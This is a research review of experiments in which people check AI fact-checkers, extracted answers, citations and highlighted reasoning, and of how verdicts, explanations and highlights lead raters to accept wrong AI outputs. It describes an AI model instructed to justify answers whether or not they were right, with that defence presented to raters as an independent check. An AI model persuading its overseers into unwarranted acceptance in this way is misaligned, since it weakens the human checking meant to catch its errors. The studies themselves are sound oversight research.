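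The explanation of certainty quoted the words "not all tea bags" as a reason for the AI to be less sure, so a participant could reject the verdict without opening anything. It also misquoted the plastic content of the bags as 10–30% instead of the source's 20–30%, so quotations did not always match the source even in a controlled experiment.

The evidence was also easier to check than ten Wikipedia passages. Each claim had only two texts, and several came from articles that had already fact-checked the claim. One text about a supposed satanic hotel in Texas includes the words "the claim is fabricated". Warren and colleagues caution that people may be less alert to selective quotation when the evidence is longer or more complex.

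The two experiments also made different comparisons. Si and colleagues compared giving raters an explanation with giving them no help, so the verdict may have misled raters as much as the reasoning did. In Warren and colleagues' study, everyone saw the verdict, so the comparison shows only what the explanation added. Neither study compared evidence alone with evidence and a verdict but no explanation, although Jain and colleagues did include a form of help that gave evidence without a verdict.

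The results also do not rule out some harm. People followed wrong advice four percentage points more often when they saw an explanation of the verdict than when they saw no explanation. With about 276 judgments in each group, the true difference could be anywhere from a fall of about 4 points to a rise of about 12, and the range would be wider if it accounted for each person making several judgments.

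Warren and colleagues' experiment can't establish their claim that access to evidence enabled people to evaluate the AI successfully, because every group had the evidence. We don't know how often people without it would have accepted the wrong advice; it might have been 36% of the time, or 60%. Comparing those who opened the texts with those who didn't would not isolate the effect of the evidence either, since people who distrusted the AI tended to rely on the evidence more.

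Four of Si and colleagues' groups judged claims alone, with retrieved passages, with a written explanation, or with both. Adding passages to a bare claim raised accuracy from 59% to 73%. Adding them to an explanation raised it from 74% to roughly 77% and took an extra 1.7 minutes per claim. The explanation already contained much of what the passages could add, and when it was wrong, most raters followed it even though they could see the passages.

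## Rating chatbot sentences with nine kinds of AI assistance

An AI fact-checker can give raters quotations, an explanation, a verdict and a confidence score. Jain and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, showed different combinations of these to different groups of raters, whereas Si and colleagues' raters saw an explanation and a verdict together. Showing quotations with the search results they came from raised accuracy from 67.3% to 73.3%, and no other display raised it significantly. Adding an explanation and verdicts helped raters more when the AI was right but misled them when it was wrong. The evidence for this harm is stronger than the evidence that quotations help. Quotations made little difference when raters with more practice did the same task.

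### The sentences and the fact-checker

Jain and colleagues took real conversations with Gemini, Google's chatbot, from late 2023 and early 2024 and split the answers into sentences. A rater saw the user's question, the whole answer and one target sentence, and decided whether every factual claim in that sentence was accurate. In an example from the paper, the question is why some lakes are green and the target sentence is "These elements act as fertilizers for algae." To check the claim, the rater first has to learn from the rest of the answer that the elements are phosphorus and nitrogen.

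Three people trained in fact-checking had already labelled each sentence, and their majority vote was the reference label. The final set contained 1,918 sentences.

The fact-checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, that the team had trained on demonstrations written by people. It works in five steps:

1. It splits the sentence into separate factual claims.
2. It searches the web for evidence for and against each claim. Each search returns about five pages, with a short extract from each.
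3. It selects the most relevant quotations from those extracts, and software checks that the wording is exact.
4. It explains what the quotations show about each claim and gives a verdict on it.
5. It gives a verdict on the whole sentence.

The team ran the fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and kept the runs that passed an automatic format check, about 33 on average. The majority verdict of these runs became the AI's rating, and the share of runs that agreed with it became the AI's confidence. For example, if 30 of 33 runs return "accurate", the confidence is 0.91.

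The AI was right on 87.7% of all the sentences, but on only about 60% of the 280 sentences where its confidence was 0.62 or lower. The team used those 280 for its main comparison because people rated them more accurately than the AI did. The quotations that raters saw in that comparison therefore came from an AI whose verdict was wrong about 40% of the time.

### Ten groups of raters

The team divided a pool of paid raters from Prolific into ten groups and ran ten experiments in parallel. Each group had about 72 people, who rated an average of 36 sentences each. Everyone could search the web. One group had no other help, and the other nine saw different parts of the fact-checker's output:

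- One group saw the AI's search queries and the results, with a link and a short extract for each page.
- One group saw the search results and the AI's selected quotations, which were usually a couple of sentences long.
- Six groups saw various combinations of the explanation (always with quotations), the verdicts and the confidence score. Two of these groups saw a verdict on the sentence without any quotations.
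- One group saw a debate, made up of two complete outputs that argued for opposite verdicts, without confidence scores.

An example display in the paper shows how an explanation can hide a disagreement between sources. The verdict on a sentence about vitamin C in strawberries is "accurate", with 95% confidence. According to the explanation, adults need 40 mg a day and 100 g of strawberries provide 58.8 mg. That figure comes from one source, but a quotation from another gives a general range of 5 to 50 mg per 100 g, which the explanation omits. The verdict is probably still right, but a rater who reads the explanation first may never notice that the numbers differ, whereas one who sees only the quotations has to compare them.

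### Accuracy with each display

The table shows the average accuracy of individual raters on the 280 sentences. It also splits the results by whether the AI's verdict was right, even for groups that did not see the verdict.

| What raters saw besides their own searches | All 280 sentences | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | no significant change | no significant change |
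| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Quotations, explanation and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
| Quotations, explanation, verdicts and confidence | no significant change | 84% | about 45% |
| Debate | 64.9% | no significant change | no significant change |

(The two figures of about 45% are estimates from the reported averages and regression coefficients.)

The paper gives two accuracy figures for unaided raters, 69.3% in a figure caption and 67.3% in the appendix. The lower one fits the other results. The AI was right on about 60% of these sentences. Unaided raters scored 71.3% on those and 61.5% on the rest, which gives 67.4% overall (0.6 × 71.3 + 0.4 × 61.5). Quotations therefore added about six points, not the four that the caption's figure would give.

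### How secure the gain from quotations is

The gain from quotations has a p value of .023, and Jain and colleagues report no correction for testing nine displays. The simplest correction, Bonferroni, divides the usual threshold of .05 by the number of tests, giving .0056, which the result does not meet. If none of the displays had any effect and the tests were independent, at least one of the nine would produce a p value of .023 or lower about 19% of the time. That figure is approximate because the tests all compare against the same unaided group.

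Even without a correction, the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from about 1 point to about 11. The statistical model allows for differences between raters but not between sentences, so it provides little evidence about whether the gain would appear on other sentences.

It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the quotations. The AI had picked them from the extracts in the search results, which the group with search results alone could also read. The 4.6-point gap between the two groups is therefore an estimate of what raters gained from having the AI pick out the most relevant text, but it was not significant (p > .11). A larger experiment would be needed to show that selecting quotations is better than giving raters only the search results.

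The results also don't show how many false sentences the quotations helped raters catch. Jain and colleagues divide the sentences by whether the AI's verdict was right, not by whether the sentences were true. A wrong verdict can mean that the AI accepted a false sentence or rejected a true one, so an error detection rate can't be calculated from these figures.

### Evidence with and without a verdict

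The evidence that verdicts do harm is stronger. On sentences that the AI got wrong, raters who saw the quotations, explanation and verdicts did about 16 points worse than unaided raters (p < .001), with or without a confidence score. Both results would remain significant after correcting for eighteen tests (nine displays, each tested on the AI's right and wrong verdicts).

A verdict and a confidence score without evidence also led to over-reliance, but the p value was .042, which would not be significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A verdict alone caused no significant harm. Raters may find a verdict easier to ignore when it has no reasons or percentage attached.

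Quotations without a verdict raised observed accuracy by 2.5 points where the AI was wrong, but the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 6 points to a rise of about 10. Where the AI was right, quotations raised accuracy by 8 points (p = .009), which also narrowly misses significance after correction for nine tests.

Jain and colleagues suggest that quotations can be useful even when the AI draws the wrong conclusion from them. This is plausible, since a fact-checker can find the right page and misread it. But Jain and colleagues did not check whether the quotations were misleading, so their experiment does not show how well raters resist a misleading quotation. One-sided quotations misled people in Perez and colleagues' experiment, but those people saw no other text. Jain and colleagues' raters could also read the other search results and look for more evidence online.

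Whether to hide the AI's verdict depends on how often it is right. Compared with showing quotations alone, showing quotations, explanation and verdicts raised accuracy by about 7 points where the AI was right and lowered it by about 19 where it was wrong. The two displays would give equal accuracy if the AI were right on about 73% of the sentences (19/26), assuming that raters behaved the same way on easier sentences. The estimate from Si and colleagues' data is similar, at about 70%.

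The AI was right on only 60% of the 280 sentences, so hiding its verdict made sense for them. At higher confidence levels, some other displays gave better results than quotations, but the AI alone was more accurate than people with any kind of help. Quotations without verdicts were therefore best suited to the sentences that people most needed to check.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind report, describes the same danger. If an AI assistant gives raters the answer with a persuasive explanation, they may always defer to it, which would leave little point in having a person check.

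Raters also failed to use some correct help. Even when shown the explanation and verdicts, they were wrong on about 14% of the sentences that the AI had judged correctly. Under-reliance was greatest among those who saw only search results or the debate. They did no better than unaided raters where the AI was right and no worse where it was wrong, so they may have ignored the material. The debate contained twice as much text as the next longest display, and the team had not trained its model to argue for both sides. Accuracy was significantly lower with the debate than with quotations (p = .003).

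### Time and bonuses

Across the ten experiments, raters completed 14.2 ratings an hour, or about one every four minutes. The appendix shows the average time for each display in a bar chart without numbers. All nine displays slowed raters down. Raters took the longest with search results alone, and they took much longer with quotations than with no help.

This is the opposite of the result in Parrish and colleagues' 90-second experiment, where quotations helped judges find the right part of a story faster. Jain and colleagues' raters had no single text to search. They may have read the quotations as well as doing their own research, and the team suggests that quotations led them to visit more of the linked pages.

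Extra time alone probably doesn't explain the gain in accuracy. The group with search results spent the most time per sentence and gained only 1.4 points. The team also offered some new raters a bonus that doubled their pay for the hour if at least 80% of their ratings were correct. The bonus slowed unaided raters too, but their accuracy rose only from 67.3% to 68.9%, an increase that was not significant.

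Raters with both a bonus and quotations scored 72.4%, 3.5 points higher than unaided raters with a bonus, but the difference was not significant (p = .348). The unaided raters had worked a week earlier, so this comparison is less well controlled than the main one. The bonus did not stop raters from over-relying on the explanation and verdicts.

### The effect of practice

Jain and colleagues later repeated four of the conditions with raters from the same pool, who by then had more fact-checking experience. About 470 people took part in each experiment, and each group rated sentences from the full set of 1,918. Unaided raters were right 82.7% of the time, up from 75.1% in the first wave.

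Unaided accuracy on the 280 difficult sentences was 74.1%, compared with 67.3% in the ten parallel experiments. Experienced raters without help did about as well as less experienced raters had done with quotations.

Quotations no longer gave a significant improvement. The paper reports a p value of .647 for a slightly larger set, in which the AI's confidence was up to 0.70, and the result on the 280 sentences was also not significant. The full display, with quotations, explanation, verdicts and confidence, now lowered overall accuracy from 74.1% to 70.0% (p = .004). This drop would remain significant after correction for the three displays in this wave.

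An experienced rater may already know how to find the passages the AI would quote, and so gain less from seeing them. Such a rater also stands to lose more accuracy by accepting the AI's verdict. The AI was right on about 60% of these sentences, 7 percentage points below unaided raters in the parallel experiments and 14 points below unaided raters in the later wave.

Practice is only one possible reason for the higher unaided accuracy. Less careful raters may have stopped taking part. People in this wave could join more than one group, so some members of the unaided group may have learned from the AI's output in an earlier experiment. Some may also have seen the same sentences before. Jain and colleagues do not report tracking individual raters over time, which would help separate these explanations.

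The decline in the value of quotations could be due to chance. Quotations added 6 points in the parallel experiments, 3.5 points among raters with a bonus, and one or two points in the later wave. The estimate from the later wave is uncertain enough that the true gain could be nearly 6 points. All three results are consistent with a constant benefit of three or four points, but also with a benefit that shrinks as raters improve.

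### Combining AI and human ratings

Jain and colleagues also combined the two kinds of rating. They used the AI's rating when its confidence was above 0.62 and the majority vote of human raters otherwise. People therefore decided 280 of the 1,918 sentences, or 14.6%. The AI was right on about 92.4% of the others, so if *h* is the accuracy of the human majority on the 280, then

combined accuracy = 0.854 × 92.4% + 0.146 × *h*.

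Raising *h* by 10 points raises combined accuracy by only about 1.5.

| Who rated the 280 sentences | Human majority right on the 280 | Combined accuracy on all 1,918 |
|---|---|---|
| AI | | 87.7% |
| Unaided people, first wave | about 71% | 89.3% |
| People with quotations, extra round | 84.5% | 91.3% |
| Unaided people, later wave | about 78% | 90.3% |
| People with quotations, later wave | about 80% | 90.5% |

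(The approximate figures are calculated from the combined accuracy.)

Adding unaided human ratings to the AI's improved accuracy by 1.6 points over the AI alone (p = .012), or about 31 more sentences rated correctly. Using ratings from people with quotations instead added another two points (p = .001), which Jain and colleagues attribute to the quotations. But the unaided ratings came from the first wave, while the ratings with quotations came from an extra round after the ten parallel experiments, open to everyone who had taken part in them. The team acknowledges that practice could have contributed to the gain.

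The other experiments provide a rough estimate of how much. When both groups worked at the same time, quotations raised individual accuracy on the 280 sentences by 6 points. The same improvement in majority votes would raise combined accuracy by about 0.9 points, less than half of the two-point step. In the later wave, unaided raters reached 90.3%, so they achieved half of the step without quotations.

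Those later raters had more practice than the people in the extra round, which may exaggerate the effect of practice. But the majority votes in the later wave used an average of 3.6 ratings per sentence, compared with 5.5 in the first wave, and smaller groups usually make less accurate decisions. Quotations probably account for about half of the two-point step, but their share could be much smaller. In the later wave, where both groups worked over the same period, quotations added only 0.2 points to combined accuracy.

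Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* that the number of votes can reverse a result. On one set of factual questions, they had about seven unaided ratings per question but only about three from raters with AI help. The unaided majority vote was more accurate because it drew on more ratings, which made the help look harmful. They removed the extra ratings before their final analysis.

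Jain and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.62 because it gave the best results on the same 1,918 sentences they used to measure the gain. This tends to make the gain look larger than it would be on new sentences. In the later wave, the best thresholds for new human ratings were between 0.62 and 0.75, which is reassuring, but that wave reused the same sentences and AI ratings.

### Combining ratings on other tasks

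Jain led two further studies that chose their thresholds on separate data, and the gains largely disappeared. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5-mini on questions about subjects such as science, long texts and deception. The AI alone was right on 68.9% of the test questions, and adding unaided human answers where it was unsure raised this to 69.3%. The study was too small to show whether the 0.4-point difference was real.

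There was less to gain in that study, because people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions. The AI's confidence also did little to identify those questions. On the deception tasks, its confidence distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones no better than chance, whereas the confidence of Jain and colleagues' fact-checker had matched its accuracy fairly well.

Shi and colleagues found more room for improvement but no reliable way to achieve it. They collected ratings from 416 people on 3,957 questions related to AI safety. Always choosing correctly between the AI's answer and the human rating would have raised accuracy from 65.3% for the AI alone to 78.0%. But across 260 combinations of dataset, human ratings and confidence measure, even using the rule that performed best on the test questions in each case was on average 0.3 points less accurate than using the better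 of the two sources alone. Combining them based on confidence therefore seems to work only when the AI's confidence shows where people are likely to do better.

Both studies also showed raters possible answers. When Xu and colleagues gave raters the AI's two most likely answers with short explanations, accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the AI was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong. The 5.3-point gain was not significant. Xu and colleagues call this overreliance, but it does not meet this report's definition because accuracy did not fall below that of unaided raters.

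Shi and colleagues did find such a fall when they showed raters three candidate answers in random order, each with a short reason. On questions that the AI answered wrongly, the raters' majority vote was right 20.6% of the time, compared with 36.7% without help. The records do not show that people were randomly assigned to groups, so other differences between the groups may have contributed.

The largest drop, 26.3 points, was on factual questions that usually require a web search. The assistant that wrote the candidate answers could not search the web, so raters saw its conclusions without retrieved evidence. Shi and colleagues recommend further study of displays that show evidence without a verdict, but neither follow-up study tested one.

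## Extracts compared with whole documents

Jain and colleagues' raters could always search the web, so quotations added to what they could read. In other tools, an extract replaces the document, so the rater has less to read but can't look up anything the extract leaves out. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found that, compared with raters who had a whole article, raters who saw three paragraphs of it took 28% less time and were 2.6 percentage points less accurate, though the accuracy gap was small enough to be chance. Raters who saw only an AI's explanation were faster still, but they missed roughly 60% of the errors.

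### Checking facts that an AI extracted

Researchers and lawyers use AI tools to fill in tables from large document collections, and someone must then check the entries. Irons and colleagues, at Australia's national science agency, set up a small version of this task with three articles about threatened animals from The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025, answered five questions about each article: where the study took place, what digital technology it used, what threatens the animal, what the main finding was, and what actions the article recommends.

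All fifteen answers were right. To give raters errors to find, the researchers asked the same model for plausible wrong answers and mixed them in, making an average of 30% of the answers wrong. For an article about the capercaillie, a large grouse, the wrong location was Alberta instead of Scotland, which is easy to check. The main finding was harder to check. The correct answer was that leaving food out for predators reduced nest predation from 53% to 22% and increased the number of chicks per hen by 130%. The wrong answer was that it raised breeding success by 35% and cut predator sightings by 70%.

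The researchers recruited 162 people through Prolific and put 54 in each of three groups, which saw:

- the full article as a searchable PDF
- three paragraphs from the article
- an explanation by GPT-OSS-20B

Raters marked each of the 15 answers as correct or incorrect and said how sure they were. Raters who were given paragraphs or explanations could not open the article.

BM25, a standard search formula, selected the paragraphs. It ranks text by the words it shares with a query and gives rare words more weight. The query combined the AI's answer with the name of the question, so when the answer was wrong, paragraphs that resembled the wrong answer ranked higher.

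The explanations had a more serious bias. The researchers told raters that "a different AI will check the answer", but the explanations came from the same model that gave the answer, and it was told to justify the answer whether or not it was right. For some wrong answers, the model explained why they were wrong anyway. For the rest, raters read a one-sided defence and had reason to think it was an independent check. A model told to look for mistakes would probably have misled them less.

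### Speed and missed errors

| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per answer (correct judgments only) | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Acceptance rate | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Correct answers accepted (estimate) | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Error detection rate (estimate) | 74% | 81% | 40% |

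The differences in time are all significant, but those in accuracy are not (p = .08). The groups may still differ in accuracy. The reported test statistic implies a standard error of about two points for the gap between any two groups, so paragraphs could have lowered raters' accuracy by as much as 7 points or raised it by about 2.

The last two rows of the table are not in the paper, but they follow from accuracy and acceptance if exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. With *a* as the share of correct answers that raters accept and *d* as the error detection rate,

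accuracy = 0.7*a* + 0.3*d*

acceptance rate = 0.7*a* + 0.3(1 − *d*).

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes *a* and gives *d* = 0.5 + (accuracy − acceptance rate)/0.6. For the full article, this is 0.5 + (0.857 − 0.715)/0.6, or about 74%. If the true share of wrong answers were 28% or 32%, the estimates of *d* would change by about two percentage points at most.

Irons and colleagues also show error detection in a bar chart, and their tests of it fit these estimates. Raters given explanations caught significantly fewer errors than raters given paragraphs (by 1.78 standard deviations) or the full article (by 1.18), so explanations almost certainly reduced error detection. Error detection was 7 points higher with paragraphs than with the full article, but the tests and estimates together imply a standard error of about five points for that difference, so it is unclear whether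 paragraphs helped.

Explanations did not save time for a rater whose job is to find mistakes. If the recorded times applied to every judgment, a rater would catch about 17 errors an hour with the full article, 26 with paragraphs and 17 with explanations. These figures are rough because the times leave out wrong judgments, including every missed error. About 85% of the explanation group's correct judgments were acceptances of correct answers, compared with 71 to 74% in the other groups. If accepting a correct answer is quicker than finding a mistake, the 25.4-second figure makes explanations look faster than they were.

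Raters who missed most of the errors were as confident as everyone else. They had more trust in the AI that had extracted the answers, rating it 5.4 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.1 among raters given the full article and 4.3 among those given paragraphs. They trusted the explanations no more than the other groups trusted the article or the paragraphs. Irons and colleagues suggest that people who accept more answers may conclude that the system producing them is accurate and then check less carefully.

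By the table's estimates, raters would be more accurate overall with explanations than with paragraphs if more than about 74% of the answers were right, and more accurate than with the full article if more than about 82% were right. The first threshold is close to the 70% and 73% calculated from the experiments by Si and Jain and their colleagues. A good extraction model will often exceed it, as this one did before the researchers added errors. But if 90% of the answers were right, raters with explanations would score about 92%, barely more than the 90% they would get by accepting every answer unread.

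The results cover only raters who looked at the evidence, because Irons and colleagues discarded a rater's work on an article if the rater never opened the PDF or, in the other two groups, opened the evidence for fewer than four of the five answers. They replaced anyone who did this on two or more articles. The raters were members of the public with no stake in the data, and the study used only fifteen questions about three short articles. Specialists checking their own datasets might behave differently.

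### Why raters rejected correct answers

For every 100 answers, raters given paragraphs rejected about seven more than raters given the full article. By the estimates above, roughly five of those seven answers were correct.

Irons and colleagues tentatively suggest that raters preferred to reject an answer when the paragraphs were not enough to confirm it. For example, one correct answer about the capercaillie lists predators, changes in spring weather, and the loss of eggs and chicks as threats. If the three paragraphs covered the predators but not the weather, a rater could not confirm the whole list, had no article to consult, and had no "can't tell" button. Goyal and colleagues' participants also accepted fewer correct answers when their second paragraph was useless.

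This caution may also explain part of the 81% error detection rate. A rater who rejects whatever the paragraphs fail to confirm will reject a wrong answer even if nothing in them contradicts it.

The extra rejections matter most if the tool deletes rejected answers without review, because the dataset then loses correct facts, especially complicated ones. If a second person checks every rejected answer, five unnecessary rejections in 100 add a few minutes of work.

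### Single facts and summaries

Irons and colleagues then split the answers by type. Locations and technologies were "simple" answers, which usually come from one place in the article. Threats, main findings and recommended actions were "synthesized" answers, which are lists or summaries that may draw on several parts of the article.

For simple answers, accuracy did not differ significantly among the three displays. For synthesized answers, raters with the full article were more accurate than those with explanations (p = .02). They were also more accurate than those with paragraphs, but not significantly (p = .08). Most of the difference in how often raters accepted answers also came from synthesized answers. Raters accepted these most often with explanations and least often with paragraphs, and the difference between paragraphs and the full article was significant (p = .02). This is consistent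 with raters rejecting answers that three paragraphs could only partly confirm.

The researchers made this split after their main analysis and call it exploratory, but it agrees with other evidence. In an earlier experiment they cite, by Butcher and colleagues, people worked faster with extracts than when they searched the full text, but they missed more of the relevant information. Perez and colleagues' readers lost about nine points of accuracy when extracts replaced short exam texts. A few paragraphs seem to be enough for checking a place name, but checking a summary of an article's findings requires the whole article.

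Raters can use extracts and whole documents together. In Parrish and colleagues' study, judges who had quotations and the full story were faster and more accurate than judges who had only the story. Irons and colleagues gave each rater only one kind of evidence to measure each kind's effect separately, and left combinations to future work.

### Citations to a few words

A citation can point to an entire document or to the few words that support a sentence. In *Attribute First, then Generate*, Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) timed raters using both kinds of citation. In their system, Gemini Pro, a Google model from December 2023, first copies relevant spans of text from the source documents. It then groups the spans, writes a sentence from each group, and cites the spans in that group. In the comparison system, ALCE, the same model cites whole documents as it writes.

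Six trained raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk checked summaries of news articles and answers to questions. They had the source documents on screen and judged whether the cited text fully supported each sentence.

| Text and type of citation | Average cited text per sentence (tokens) | Sentences judged fully supported | Seconds to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, whole documents | 844 | 89.3% | 47 |
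| Summaries, short spans | 75 | 79.9% | 22 |
| Answers, whole documents | 2,153 | 87.6% | 59 |
| Answers, short spans | 48 | 94.4% | 35 |

(A token is a word or part of a word.)

Short spans cut checking time by 53% for summaries and 41% for answers. Raters saved about 25 seconds in both cases, although the documents cited in answers were two and a half times as long. Few people can read 2,153 tokens, or roughly 1,600 words, in 59 seconds, so raters with whole documents must have skimmed them, searched for keywords, or relied on what they remembered from checking earlier sentences.

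The percentages in the table describe the citations, not the raters' accuracy. Slobodkin and colleagues had no reference labels, so they couldn't tell whether people with short spans caught more or fewer unsupported sentences than people with whole documents. When three raters judged the same sentences, their agreement was only fair (kappa 0.37). The two systems also wrote different sentences, so some of the time saved may have come from sentences that were easier to check.

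In summaries, extracts were faster to check than whole documents, but one sentence in five lacked full support, compared with one in nine for whole documents. Many of these failures were small. Raters found partial support for about 42% of 109 sentences that counted as unsupported, and the missing details were often in the same sentence as the cited words or the one next to it. If raters could settle all the partly supported cases by reading a little further, the share of supported summary sentences would rise from 80% to about 88%, almost the same as with whole documents, but raters would lose some of the time they had saved.

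Answers that cited short spans were faster to check and better supported. So shorter citations don't have to be less accurate, at least when the model selects its evidence before it writes.

### Evidence one sentence at a time

A fixed extract has to be the right length for every claim. In *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification*, Alt, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) let the rater decide when to stop reading. Their interface shows one sentence of evidence, and the rater can either judge the claim or ask for the next one.

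This saves reading only if the useful sentences come first. In one example from the paper, the claim is that the album *Telos* was by a band formed in New York City. To refute it, a rater needs both a sentence that credits the album to the band Forevermore and a sentence that says Forevermore formed in Indianapolis. A second sentence crediting the album to the band would be relevant but redundant. Alt and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o, a 2024 model, choose the most useful sentence first, then the one that added most to it, and so on until it had ranked every sentence.

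Five computer science students judged 100 claims from existing fact-checking datasets by clicking "support", "refute" or "can't decide". For comparison, they judged claims using a fixed set of AI-selected sentences, all shown at once. Each student saw 20 claims in each form and never saw the same claim twice. Each claim therefore received one judgment per form, so the percentages are also counts out of 100.

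| | Ranked sentences, one at a time | Fixed selection |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdict | 94% | 74% |
| Wrong verdict | 1% | 3% |
| Undecided | 5% | 23% |
| Sentences read per claim | 2.48 | 3.85 |
| Claims on which raters read more than they needed | 10% | 35% |

Most of the 20-point difference comes from undecided cases. When raters reached a verdict, they were right 94 times out of 95 with ranked sentences and 74 times out of 77 with the fixed selection. The fixed selection rarely misled them, but it often left out a sentence they needed, and they had no way to ask for more. Irons and colleagues' raters had the same problem but no "can't decide" button, and they seem to have rejected the answer instead.

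Alt and colleagues changed several things at once, so the order of the sentences may matter less than it appears to from the table. Raters with the ranked list could eventually see every candidate sentence (13 to 42 on average, depending on the dataset). A fixed selection with a "show more" button might have removed most of the undecided cases without any ranking.

The saving in reading is also uncertain. Raters with the fixed selection saw all its sentences at once, so 3.85 is the number of sentences shown, and they may have read fewer. The researchers did not record time, and clicking for each new sentence also takes time.

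A rater who stops at a sentence that seems to settle a claim may miss an exception further down the list, and the experiment was poorly suited to detect this risk. Alt and colleagues used only claims that the available evidence could settle, and they found no contradictions in the evidence for the sample claims they checked. On real web pages, where sources contradict and qualify each other, a rater who stops at the first convincing sentence could make mistakes more often than the 1% seen here. "Can't decide" could also be the right answer on such pages, but this experiment always counted it as a failure.

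Ranking works best for simple claims, as paragraphs did in the study by Irons and colleagues. In tests without human raters, Alt and colleagues scored each ranking 1 if it required reading no unnecessary sentences, 1/2 if it required reading one, 1/3 for two, and so on. GPT-4o's rankings averaged 0.94 for claims that one sentence could settle, 0.73 for those needing two, and 0.51 for those needing three or more. Only some newer models did better. In a test on half of the claims, OpenAI's o3, from 2025, put exactly the necessary sentences first 79% of the time, compared with 73% for GPT-4o and 70% for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, also from 2025.

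Other designs start with an extract and let the reader open more of the source around it. Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution Gradients*, built a tool that shows short excerpts for and against a claim, then the page each one came from, then the studies that page cites. Fifteen graduate and medical students spent ten minutes reviewing the evidence for one claim with this tool, and ten minutes on a different claim with a chatbot that answered questions about the same kind of papers. They rewrote each claim, and an evaluator who didn't know which tool they had used gave the rewrites made with the excerpt tool higher marks (4.00 on average, against 2.87 with the chatbot). The excerpt tool also sorted and explained the evidence, so the study can't show how much the gradual display contributed.

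### When a citation is too short

Models may cite poorly when they have to cite single sentences. In *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave four open models (8 to 120 billion parameters) long documents divided into numbered blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 sentences. The models answered questions and cited the blocks that supported each statement. An AI judge then scored whether each cited block was relevant and whether the cited blocks together supported the statement.

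Longer blocks contain more evidence, so Wang and colleagues compared only statements with similar amounts of cited text. They made 16 comparisons, covering four models at four levels of total text. The shortest available blocks never gave the best citations. Blocks of four or eight sentences were best in 12 comparisons, and longer blocks were best in the other four. When Llama 3.3 70B cited 8 to 15 sentences per statement, its citation score rose from 0.37 with single sentences to 0.67 with blocks of eight. Block length had little effect on whether the answers were correct.

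In one example, the document names a medieval figure, Alberic III, in one sentence and gives the relationship needed for the answer in the sentences that follow. With single-sentence blocks, the model answered correctly but cited only the sentence with his name, which did not support the answer. With longer blocks, one block contained all the necessary sentences, so the citation was sufficient to support the answer.

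The scoring somewhat favours long blocks because it counts a block as relevant if any part of it is. A block of eight sentences can therefore count as relevant when only one of them is useful. Wang and colleagues reply that the other half of the score, which measures whether the cited text as a whole supports the statement, does not have this bias and usually fell at the longest block lengths. That fall is good evidence that very long blocks are worse. It is less informative about how much of the gain from one sentence to eight is real, because much of that gain came from the relevance half of the score.

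Wang and colleagues' results also conflict in part with those of Slobodkin and colleagues, whose short spans supported answers better than whole documents did. This may be because Wang and colleagues' models wrote and cited at the same time, while Slobodkin and colleagues' system wrote each sentence from spans it had already chosen.

Short citations are meant to make checking easier, but a model restricted to single sentences may cite many of them. For statements with 8 to 15 cited sentences, the models cited about nine separate sentences, and the judge found only 30 to 39% of them relevant. A person checking such a statement has to find about nine fragments in a long document, most of which don't help.

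Wang and colleagues did not measure how well people check citations of different lengths, and they call for experiments that record success rate and time per item. Irons and colleagues recorded both, but none of their groups saw single sentences. The only hint about the best length for people comes from Wang and colleagues' experience of labelling 200 statements themselves to test their AI judge. They often had to read beyond citation blocks of one or two sentences to judge the claim. With blocks of 16 or more sentences, they spent most of their effort finding the relevant part.

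## Evidence marked or extracted in AI answers to questions

A highlight leaves the rest of the text on the screen, unlike an extract. In a 2025 test on AI answers, highlights cut raters' time by a quarter. But raters with highlights accepted 45% of the wrong answers, compared with 28% for raters who saw the same answers in plain text. Two older studies help explain when marked or extracted evidence is useful. One varied the quality of highlights, and the other compared quotations shown on a screen with quotations read aloud.

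### Highlights in an AI's reasoning

Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025), in *HoT*, prompted AI models to mark the key facts in a question, and then to mark the places in their step-by-step answer that use those facts. Raters saw the marked words as coloured highlights. Here is a shortened example, with the key facts in bold:

| Problem | AI's answer |
|---|---|
| A youth club will pay **1/5** of the cost of a music festival. Arash has **¥90** and the festival costs **¥420**. How much money is he missing? | The club pays **1/5** of **¥420**, which is ¥84. Arash has **¥90**. The festival costs **¥420**, so he is missing ¥420 − ¥90 = ¥330. |

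The model marked the right facts and used all of them, but did not subtract the club's ¥84. Arash is missing ¥246. This was one of the wrong answers that raters accepted.

The test used 60 correct and 60 wrong answers by models from 2024. Half were answers to arithmetic word problems from a set called GSM-Symbolic, and half were answers to questions from DROP, which require counting or calculating something from a passage. For the comparison group, the researchers removed the highlights but left the wording of the answers unchanged.

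The researchers randomly assigned each of the 63 student raters to one version. Each student judged whether ten answers were correct. They had two minutes per answer and could not use scratch paper or outside sources.

| | Plain text | Highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds per answer | 62.38 | 47.26 |
| Correct answers accepted | 78.82% | 84.48% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 27.79% | 45.17% |
| Error detection rate | 72.21% | 54.83% |
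| Accuracy if 50% of answers are correct | 75.5% | 69.7% |
| Accuracy if 90% of answers are correct | 78.2% | 81.5% |

(The last two rows are calculated from the others.)

Highlights made raters more willing to accept both correct and incorrect answers. By the break-even method used for written explanations, highlights raise overall accuracy if 5.66*p* > 17.38(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of answers that are correct, which means *p* must be above about 75%. Earlier experiments with AI explanations had similar thresholds of 70 to 74%.

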